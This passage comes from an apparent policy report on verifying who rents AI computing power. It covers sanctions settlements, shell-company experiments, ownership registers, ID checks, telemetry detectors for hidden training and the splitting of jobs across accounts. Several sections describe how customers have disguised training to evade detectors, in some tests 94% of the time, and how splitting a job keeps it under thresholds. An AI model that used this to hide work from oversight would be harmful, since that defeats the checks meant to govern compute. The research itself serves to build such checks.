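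A settlement from October 2026 shows that a name check can prove little when somebody else supplies the name. A Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment and software, sold to a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missile systems but named another factory as the end user. The National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement* says that the company's compliance team screened all nine orders in OFAC's case. Seven contained the missile maker's email addresses or its delivery address. When Extreme asked about the customer's military connections in 2020, its distributor replaced the missile maker's website with the other factory's and called the earlier reference a mistake. Extreme accepted this and approved the orders, although it could have found the contradiction by comparing the distributor's answer with the orders.

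Exporters can sometimes identify the end customer even when they sell through a distributor. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, settled with BIS for $2 million in October 2026 over sales and updates to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and other restricted companies. The sales went through distributors in Japan and China, but the transaction documents named the final customer, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Lambda had no written export procedures and no trained staff to act on this information. It also kept making updates available to an existing customer after the government had listed that customer.

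### Why a rental is easier to stop

A person who has downloaded a complete program can keep using it whatever the seller learns later, so exporters of encryption software in the 1990s could not reverse a mistaken download. Sellers of business software have more chances to catch a mistake, because customers come back for patches and may need keys. The front companies in the SAP case, 14 in all, averaged about 1,760 downloads each, and SAP could have questioned any of those downloads. Cloud providers have the most control, because the customer never possesses the machine.

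| | One-time download | Software with updates and keys | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller can see after the sale | Nothing, unless the customer returns | Later downloads and activations | Logins and use of the chips |
| What the seller can stop | Nothing | Later updates and activations | All further use |
| What the customer keeps | The program | The installed version, if it runs without a new key | Any results already copied out |

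The last row shows a limit to the advantage of renting. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips for 90 days to train an AI model, and the provider discovers on day 60 that the company is a forbidden customer. The provider can withhold the last third of the computing time. If it finds out on day 95, the company may already have copied the finished model to its own machines, and the provider can't recall it, just as SAP couldn't recall its software.

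Repeating the same check also helps less than one might expect. Suppose a hidden customer has a 5% chance each day of revealing itself, perhaps because an engineer forgets to turn on a VPN. If the days are independent, the chance that the provider has noticed nothing after 90 days is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. But if the company's network automatically sends everyone's traffic through the same VPN, the daily chance may be close to zero, and the provider would learn little more from 90 checks than from one. A provider learns more by checking different kinds of evidence over the life of the contract, such as a change in who pays the bill or the email address on a support request. Extreme's Russian subsidiary told the missile maker's staff to register on the support portal under the other factory's name, but the registrations still contained the missile maker's details.

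Software companies have one advantage over cloud providers in identifying their customers. Cadence's employees worked at their customer's site because the equipment was there, so they could see whose campus it was. A cloud provider's staff maintain machines in a data centre and may never visit the customer. They have much better records of what the machines are doing, but may know less about the people using them.

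Selling through a reseller makes this worse, though how much depends on what passes directly between the provider and the end customer. The front companies in SAP's case downloaded from SAP's own portals, so SAP could have had their IP addresses, much as Tango Card had those of its gift-card recipients. The resellers and SAP's local managers held most of the evidence of who was behind the front companies, and SAP confirmed it only by sending people to examine the resellers' records. To do the same, a cloud provider needs a contractual right to inspect its resellers' records.

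## Does an identity check reveal who controls a customer?

An identity check on a company can usually establish that the company exists and that a real person signed the contract. It is much weaker evidence of who controls the company, because most of the information about control comes from the customer. The 14 Iranian front companies among SAP's customers were registered in other countries, so they could have shown valid registration papers.

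### What a company hands over

A full check has several parts, and outsiders can confirm some of them much better than others:

| Part of the check | What a third party can confirm | What remains the customer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers | The registry can confirm that the company exists and give its registered address | Whether it does any real business, and where |
| Identity of the person signing | An identity-checking firm can examine the passport and compare the face | Whose instructions this person follows |
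| Payment details | The bank can confirm the name on the account | Whose money it is |
| Owners above a set percentage | A public register may list them, but often only repeats what the company declared | Whether the list is complete and whether anyone on it is a stand-in |
| Screening against sanctions and export lists | The provider can do this itself | Whether it has the right names to screen |
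| Repeat checks | The registry shows changes that the company has filed | Whether there are changes that nobody has filed |

Ownership is the hardest part to verify because the provider has to establish both that the named person is real and that they own the company. A passport shows only that the person is real. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) explains that professional stand-ins called nominees may serve as directors of hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. A provider may therefore check a nominee's passport correctly and still not know who owns the company.

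### Emails to 3,773 company-formation agents

Company-formation agents set up companies for clients, and many sell shell companies, which have a legal identity but no real business. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants authorities to be able to trace every company to its human owners. In practice, whether they can often depends on whether the agent asked for proof of identity.

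To find out how often agents ask, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and usually asked which identity documents the agent would need. (The researchers wrote from the United States but used proxy servers to make the emails appear to come from Europe and East Asia.)

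The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he worked in government procurement and lived in a country such as Guinea or Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Under official guidance, agents should treat such details as warning signs. Other versions mentioned the identification rule, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

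The table gives results for the international sample, which included only 63 American agents. "Certified ID" means a certified copy of a government photo document, which the researchers took to be the international standard.

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
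| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Mentioned the rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

Agents refused the customer who looked corrupt less often than the baseline customer, and demanded certified ID from him less often. They would have done both more often if they had paid attention to risk. They were more cautious about the possible terrorist, but mainly by not answering him.

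It is hard to tell why an agent didn't reply. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to agents who had never replied, about nine in ten ignored that too, so most of the silence was unrelated to risk. Non-response rates for the two risky customers were 9 and 13 percentage points above the baseline. That difference probably reflects caution, because the researchers randomly assigned which email each agent received.

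Of all replies, including those from the United States, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Agents in rich countries did worst. A customer had to approach an average of 7.8 of them to get one offer of a company without any ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that agents in rich countries complied less than those elsewhere. Findley and colleagues blame unwillingness to enforce the rules rather than the cost of enforcement, because poorer countries did better. Several places that license and inspect agents had nearly perfect records.

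The United States did not license company formation agents. In a separate sample of 1,722 US agents, 41.5% of those who replied asked for no ID, and only 10 of the full sample required certified documents. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, reduced the share of emails that drew an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. In the international sample, threatening penalties from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had no clear effect, perhaps because agents did not expect FATF to act against them.

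A dishonest customer needs only one careless agent. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails led to an offer that required no ID. If agents answer independently, someone who writes to 30 of them has a 93% chance of receiving at least one such offer (1 − 0.916³⁰). A customer could shop around for a careless cloud provider in the same way, although far fewer companies rent out thousands of AI chips.

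The researchers did not buy any companies, so some agents might have asked for documents later. The data are also old, from 2010 and 2011. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares them with a second round of about 5,400 emails sent in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new transparency laws. Offers that required no ID rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so this is weak evidence that checks got worse, but it gives no sign that they improved.

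### The same question for banks

Banks have stricter duties than company-formation agents, and regulators have fined some banks billions of dollars. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks by forming real companies and trying to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists where the companies were based. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption risk, and Pakistan represented terrorist-financing risk. The team also formed companies in Britain and the United States.

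The researchers emailed about 5,000 banks around the world, about three times each. Every email named the company's home country, gave a turnover of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and asked which documents the bank would need. Some emails also cited the rules or insisted on keeping the owner secret. The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, a rate of 22.7%. An earlier test with harmless questions had produced a similar rate, so most of the unanswered emails probably had little to do with risk.

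*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. According to the 2021 draft, demands for secrecy and links to Pakistan led to more refusals, but not to more requests for proof of who owned the company. Turnover made no significant difference either. The 116 other scholars whom the researchers surveyed had expected banks to respond strongly to risk.

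About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them, so an assistant's passport might have been enough. Findley and colleagues suspect that banks follow fixed routines. Collecting a passport copy is easy to put on a checklist, but working out who owns a company takes judgement.

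Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on cloud providers. They have less practice than banks at checking identities, but their large customers negotiate with a sales team instead of sending one email to a general address. Renting 758 H100s, enough to cross the new US threshold, would cost about $13.3 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A $10,000 investigation of the customer's owners would add less than 0.1% to that. A provider can afford a careful check, but the bank experiment gives no reason to think that a customer's size will prompt one.

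### What ownership registers can confirm

A provider could rely less on what a customer says about who owns it if a government kept a verified list of company owners. Among large economies, Britain has come closest to having one. Its public register lists "people with significant control", broadly anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. But for years Companies House, which keeps the register, did not verify the entries. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, with "Heaven" as his country of residence, and for a Mr XXXXXX.

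Since 18 November 2025, directors of UK companies and people with significant control have had to prove their identity. One year on, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments and corrected more than 75,000 pieces of personal data. Each appointment is a role, and one person can hold several, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026).

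The penalties have been small so far. The first three people convicted of acting as directors without verifying their identity received fines of between £80 and £307. Companies House can also refuse a company's annual filing until all its directors have complied, which may matter more than a fine to a company that wants to stay in business.

This check would stop Mr XXXXXX, but a nominee with a genuine passport would pass. It confirms that people on the register are who they say they are, but the company still supplies the claim that they control it. The checks also began with individuals, and Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* explains that checks on the officers of companies that control other companies would come later. Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026) reports that the government has also postponed until at least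 November 2027 the checks on people who file documents for companies.

The United States created a register of company owners and then exempted most companies from it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have required about 32 million companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against American companies and then exempted them. That left about 20,000 foreign companies covered, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). Those companies do not have to name their American owners.

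FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the data it held on Americans. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for small businesses that does not compromise national security. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026), FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027, and twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to stop it and restore the reporting duty. Two local prosecutors filed their own suit in November. About 15 million records are at stake, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

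According to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), the states argue that a foreign company can now avoid reporting its owners simply by creating an American subsidiary. Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents chips to a company registered in Delaware. Delaware's registry can confirm that the company exists but does not record its owners, and the federal government no longer asks for them. The data centre could not have searched the federal register anyway, because the law reserved it for authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks. Ending the requirement does more harm to investigators than to the data centre, because they might have used the register to check what a customer had told its provider.

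American banks must still ask a company who owns it when it opens an account. A cloud customer with an American bank account has therefore probably answered this question once, but the cloud provider does not see the answer.

In Europe, the main dispute has been over who may see ownership registers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening them to the general public violated the owners' privacy.

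### How 24 percent can become 64

Even with complete and accurate records, a provider can misjudge who controls a customer if it checks each shareholder separately. Suppose a restricted company in Beijing owns 24% of a Singapore start-up that wants to rent chips. The company also owns 60% of each of two investment firms, one in Dubai and one in London, and each firm owns 20% of the start-up. The founder owns the remaining 36%.

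| Direct shareholder | Stake in the start-up | Reaches a 25% reporting line? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 36% | Yes |
| Beijing company | 24% | No |
| Dubai firm | 20% | No |
| London firm | 20% | No |

If a form requires only direct stakes of at least 25%, the start-up will list only the founder. This leaves out the Beijing company, whose direct and indirect holdings can be added up in two ways. One is to multiply the percentages along each chain, which gives the company's share of the start-up's value: 24 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.6 × 20) = 48%. However, a company that owns 60% of a firm can normally decide how that firm votes, so the other way is to count each firm's whole stake: 24 + 20 + 20 = 64%.

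The choice of method matters when a rule sets a 50 percent threshold, as some AI companies' own bans do. The Beijing company is below the threshold by the first method and well above it by the second. OFAC uses the second method to decide whether sanctioned parties own enough of a company to put it off limits.

American bank rules count indirect holdings towards their 25% line, so a careful customer should do this sum before filling in the form. But under those rules the customer has to name only owners who are people. If the Beijing company's largest shareholder is a person with 30% of it, that person's share of the start-up is 30% of 48%, or 14.4%. The founder would again be the only name on the form, even though the Beijing company can outvote him. The new chip rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a provider has to ask about companies as well as people.

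The simplest remedy is to ask for the complete list of shareholders and repeat the request for every company on it. In this example, that takes three more requests. This check would still miss control that does not depend on shares, such as a loan that lets the lender choose the managers, or a private agreement under which the founder votes as the Beijing company wishes.

### Passports and selfies

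Some hosting and AI companies now also verify individual users. Anthropic is introducing a check for certain uses of its AI model, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The user must hold a physical government photo ID up to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. The company does not accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. The German hosting company Hetzner has adopted a similar check from the Lithuanian firm iDenfy, The Paypers reports. Software examines the document, compares its photo with the user's face and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, and staff review doubtful cases.

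iDenfy reports 99.8% accuracy, but that figure does not show how many impostors get through. If one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, a system that accepts everybody is 99.9% accurate. A useful test reports separately how many honest people the system rejects and how many fakes it accepts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published such a test in 2023. It tried 82 programs against tricks such as masks and printed photographs, and the results varied widely by program and type of trick. The test did not cover computer-generated video fed directly into the system, which has since become a larger concern. In 2024, a reporter from the news site 404 Media bought a fake ID image for $15 and used it to pass the check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, though this single case doesn't show how often such checks fail. Requiring the physical document makes this fraud harder.

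A false identity can also come with a matching false location. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. Equipment in her home made the workers appear to be in the United States.

An identity check and an IP check may miss the same customers. Suppose 10% of forbidden customers can pass each check. If the two were unrelated, only 1% would pass both. But anyone who arranges a false identity in Ohio will probably arrange an Ohio IP address too, so the true figure could be close to 10%.

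Even a perfect identity check establishes only who is at the keyboard at the time. An engineer may pass with a genuine passport while working for a company that has not disclosed its real owner.

### Privacy, cost and size

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad identity rules for AI in November 2026. It said the rules would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because honest customers will tell the truth and criminals will lie. It also cited American bank-reporting rules, which by its figures cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one for every 100,000 reports. That count leaves out investigations by other agencies that use the reports.

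The privacy objection is partly about theft. The think tank imagines an AI company that must record which customers do cybersecurity work and what they are testing. Anyone who stole those records would have a list of targets and their weak points. In a real case in October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs from a company that handled its customer support. Anthropic leaves its users' ID images with Persona, the firm that runs its checks, and does not keep its own copies. That leaves one fewer copy to steal, but a firm that runs checks for many clients may hold a very large collection of IDs.

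Both objections are weaker if only very large users have to prove who they are, as Egan and Heim proposed. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers and 50 of them rent enough chips to require a check. If each of the 50 has four owners, the provider would store 200 passports instead of at least 100,000, and it could have a person investigate every case. The Cato Institute accepts something similar when an AI company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems.

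The new US chip rule may not allow such a narrow focus, because BIS might add small customers' computing power together. A provider could still ask those customers for less information, perhaps the name and headquarters of a parent company but no passports. Egan and Heim also expected some customers to split their work to stay under a threshold. A provider that investigates only its largest accounts would need another way to notice that, say, 20 small accounts under different company names are controlled by the same customer.

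## Can usage records show what a workload is and whom it serves?

A cloud provider's usage records show fairly accurately how much computing a customer has done, and often whether the customer was training an AI model or running one. They contain very little about who the customer is, but they can help with identity checks, because a customer's usage may not match the business they described at sign-up, and 20 small accounts that belong to one customer may behave like parts of a single job.

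### What a provider can record without reading code or data

Heim and colleagues sorted providers' usage measurements by how far they reach into the customer's work. The last column below covers customers who rent whole machines and run all the software on them, as large AI developers may do.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | If the customer rents whole machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Still available |
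| Power draw, traffic between machines, traffic in and out of the data centre | Yes, for maintenance and sometimes billing | Still available from outside the machine |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some do | Depends on the customer's software |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not available |

Confidential computing, which hides code and data from the provider, mainly affects the last row.

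Providers told Heim and colleagues that they already often use chip and network readings to understand customers' jobs and improve their service. An oversight scheme would therefore need few new measurements. It would use the readings for a new purpose, to check up on customers by sorting jobs into types, comparing the results with what customers had declared and reporting mismatches to a government.

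### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many calculations a customer's chips have performed. The simplest version needs four numbers:

chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 4,000 Nvidia B200s for six weeks, which is 3,628,800 seconds. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of this peak:

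4,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just over a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations has extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators depend on developers' own figures for this and cannot independently check them. A provider's records could supply a second figure.

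The second figure would be approximate. If the chips reached only 30% of their peak speed, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. If the customer used 8-bit numbers, the peak speed would double, and at 40% of it the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵. A bill shows neither the share of peak speed reached nor the number format used. Readings of chip activity would narrow the range, but a provider may lose those readings when it rents out whole machines.

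Even an exact total would combine all of the customer's jobs. A customer that used 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations could have trained one model above the European threshold, trained five models well below it, or spent six weeks answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the total as an upper limit for any single job.

(At the same 40%, a customer with 334 B200s, just over the limit in the US chip rule, would need about 385 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.)

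### Telling training from other work

Training repeats three steps. The model processes some examples, the software works out how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the errors, and it then adjusts those numbers. Running a finished model for users, called inference, needs only the first step. The second step takes about twice as much calculation as the first, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

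A large training run should also look different from a chatbot when viewed from outside. Heim and colleagues expect a training run to keep its chips steadily busy and produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, with little traffic to the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users all the time.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the largest recent test of whether a program can recognise training from such signs. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. The jobs included training, inference, physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Once a second, the researchers took nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia chips provide without slowing the job.

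Rahman and Tajdari's detector judged 30-second stretches of these readings and was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When they left one kind of ordinary job at a time out of the data it learned from and tested it on that kind, its accuracy averaged 97.6%. It was less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. A detector that had learned from only one consumer graphics chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, although one that had learned from eight of the nine chip models scored over 99% on the ninth.

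A provider would watch a job for far longer than 30 seconds. The six-week run in the example contains 120,960 stretches of that length. At a 3.06% error rate, an innocent six-week job would produce about 3,700 false flags, so the provider would have to judge the run as a whole. That should be easier if the errors are scattered at random than if certain innocent jobs consistently look like training.

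Some training is hard to classify even when nobody is hiding anything. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which is inference, and the software adjusts the model afterwards.

The categories may also be too broad for the rule a provider has to follow. For example, a provider can't use them to tell whether a customer qualifies for the US chip rule's exception for recommender systems, because building a recommender and building a chatbot both count as training.

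### Customers who disguise their jobs

Rahman and Tajdari also acted as a customer trying to hide training. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, retraining the detector after each round. In the last round, the imagined customer knew exactly how the detector worked, and the best disguise evaded it 94% of the time. After retraining, the detector caught every disguise it had seen examples of, but only 43–87% of the training hidden by last-round disguises it had not seen.

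The detector did better on jobs that used several chips at once, as large workloads do. It caught at least 99.6% of these even when the type of disguise was new to it, partly because the chips had to exchange data in ways that were hard to conceal. However, these tests used at most eight chips in one machine, and all the experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, whereas the six-week run would take about four million.

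These results also depend on the readings being genuine. In an ordinary rental, the customer can't easily falsify the readings because the provider controls the system underneath the customer's software, but a customer who controls the whole machine might be able to. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for signs of use that would remain available even if neither the machine nor the chip could be trusted, and found that delays in calculation and memory access give some indication of how busy a chip is.

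Another option is to measure a chip's power use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other activities. Their detector sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The training step that adjusts the model was the easiest to recognise, because the chip briefly draws much less power.

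Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, again testing the detector on each without training it on that one. It caught at least 99% of the AI training hidden by three of the disguises but only 48–88% of that hidden by the fourth. They raised the lower figure to 98% or more by adding a rule written for the fourth disguise, but this doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new one.

All four disguises slowed training, by 28.1% to 69.3% depending on the disguise and the model. At those rates, a six-week run would take 58 to 137 days, and the customer would pay rent throughout. That may deter a company racing its competitors, but one that can't legally rent the chips might accept the delay.

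Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and someone must install and guard a probe. A whole building's electricity meter would be much easier to read, but it is a poor substitute because different workloads can draw the same power. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation could draw the same amount.

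### Confidentiality

Detailed readings can reveal more than the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the design of AI models, and even their parameters, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model had handled it. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has good reason to object if its provider or a government inspector keeps such records.

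Coarser measurements reduce the risk. Rahman and Tajdari used one reading a second. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million a second, but their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256. That is still about 39,000 a second, and they did not test whether a thief could use the remaining readings.

Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove selected facts about a job without showing the provider anything else. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could prove, for example, that it had not used a certain dataset in training. But a chip can only provide evidence about what it has processed, not about who owns the company that rented it.

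### Why the pattern doesn't identify the operator

If a laboratory in Toronto and one in Shanghai each trained the same openly published model, with the same software, on 4,000 B200s, the readings would be nearly identical, because the chips would do the same calculations and exchange the same data. Good detectors are built to ignore any small differences that remain. Gargiulo and Kulp's program can recognise training even when the model is unfamiliar, because it relies on features that all training shares. Those features can't distinguish one laboratory from another, and neither experiment tried to do so.

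Inference may offer slightly more evidence of whom a workload serves, because the provider can see when people are using the model. A chatbot's traffic tends to rise in its users' morning and fall at night, which suggests a time zone. But China, Singapore and Malaysia share a time zone, so this pattern does little to help enforcers of the US chip rule distinguish users in those countries. Users' requests may also pass through the developer's own servers first, in which case the provider sees only those servers' addresses.

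Usage records are more informative when the provider can compare them with what the customer has said. Egan and Heim would have providers keep watching after sign-up for customers who use far more computing power than their stated project should need, or whose usage looks like training when they had said they would only run a finished model. For example, a Singapore firm might rent 100 chips for a customer-service chatbot and a few months later have 3,000 of them training day and night. It may have raised money and changed its plans, or it may be renting for somebody else. The provider can then request the new investor's name or the contract with the new client.

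Microsoft used business records in a similar way in 2025, after the *Guardian* reported in August that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the newspaper said that Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse* reports that the review Microsoft ordered relied on business records, financial statements and internal communications, and did not open the customer's files.

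Microsoft said in September that it had found evidence for parts of the newspaper's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. It blocked several of the ministry's accounts for breaching its terms of use, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Microsoft knew from the start who the customer was, and the newspaper had told it what to look for; without the article, the 11,500 terabytes could have been any large archive.

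### False alarms in banks and in data centres

Banks monitor payments in much the same way. Software raises an alert when a customer's transactions don't fit what the bank expects, and an employee then decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. Industry estimates commonly put the share of false alarms above 90%.

Training detectors would produce many false alarms too, because hidden training is presumably rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who say they only run finished models, and ten of them are secretly training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole customers, the provider would get these results:

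| | Secret trainers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise (98.9% caught) | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Hardest disguise (43% caught) | 4 | 30 | 88% |

Those shares are not much better than the banks', but the provider has to look into only 34 to 40 customers, whereas a large bank may have to review hundreds of thousands of alerts. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, accept extra false alarms because they would rather inspect some innocent jobs than miss a dangerous one, and because they expect few companies to run jobs large enough to inspect. But Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The provider could reduce the harm by asking the customer for an explanation first.

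Banks can trace money from one company to another because they normally have a name or an account number for both the sender and the recipient of a payment. Cloud providers can't trace computing jobs this way, because a job has no recipient. When a customer copies a finished model out of the data centre, the provider can see the size of the transfer and the destination address, but the address may belong to an intermediary that forwards the data.

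### Jobs divided among accounts and providers

The customer in the six-week example could split the job among 20 accounts under different company names, each renting 200 of the 4,000 B200s. Each account would then perform about 6.5 × 10²³ operations over the six weeks, less than a tenth of the European threshold, but the total would still be 1.3 × 10²⁵.

To catch this, Seferis and Fist propose that a provider mark a job as possible training if it exceeds a limit on total operations, speed, or the capacity of the connections between machines. They suggest setting the limit on total operations at a hundredth of the legal threshold. That would be 10²³ in the example, so the provider would mark the jobs in all 20 accounts. It would then add up marked jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. Seferis and Fist argue that someone disguising a job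 can add fake activity but can't remove the calculations and traffic the job needs.

They argue for their method from stated assumptions and did not test it on real customers. One assumption is that the provider knows which jobs belong to which customer, because the method adds up each customer's jobs. If the 20 accounts belong to 20 shell companies that have passed their identity checks, the provider has no reason to add their jobs together until it notices data passing between the accounts. Detecting those transfers may be enough within one provider, because all the traffic crosses its own network. AI companies also look for networks of linked accounts among their own users.

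The task is much harder if the 20 accounts are with 20 providers. Each provider sees one medium-sized customer exchanging data with outside addresses, and none can calculate the total. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using codes in place of customers' names. But Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other about their customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share such information with the government. The US chip rule that followed in November does not require rival providers to compare usage.

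When a customer moves a job from one provider to the next, each provider can see how fast the customer is computing, even if it sees only a month of the run. This partly makes up for the missing records. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three years to finish, by which time its model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be only about 117 B200s. A provider that questioned every customer above that size would question many ordinary businesses.

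Heim and colleagues thought developers would find it hard to divide a job among enough providers to stay under a legal threshold. If a law sets its threshold just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. Seferis and Fist similarly assume that fewer than ten providers in the world could host a leading model's training. Many more could host one-twentieth of the six-week run, a share that needs only 200 chips. The telecoms company in Jakarta whose chips INF Tech used had about 2,300.

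Distance used to be another obstacle, because chips that train a model together normally must share their adjustments after every step. For a model with 100 billion internal numbers stored in 16 bits each, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes, or 20 million gigabytes over 100,000 steps. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, which would leave 40,000 gigabytes. They think providers would still notice it, partly because the transfers would come at regular intervals. They also note that the experiments used only 32 chips and small models.

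More recent work takes the possibility more seriously. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that training across several sites raises the risk that customers will split jobs to avoid the rules, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that developers may be able to train leading models without a single large data centre. A provider could then recognise its share of such a job only if other providers told it about theirs.

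## Can an outsider verify where the machines are?

A cloud provider knows where its own machines are, but a regulator or chip seller often has only the provider's word, which is weak evidence when the owner of the machines is the suspect. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, says that smuggling usually starts with a shell company or distributor legally importing chips into a country such as Malaysia. It then relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

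### Papers, power bills and visits

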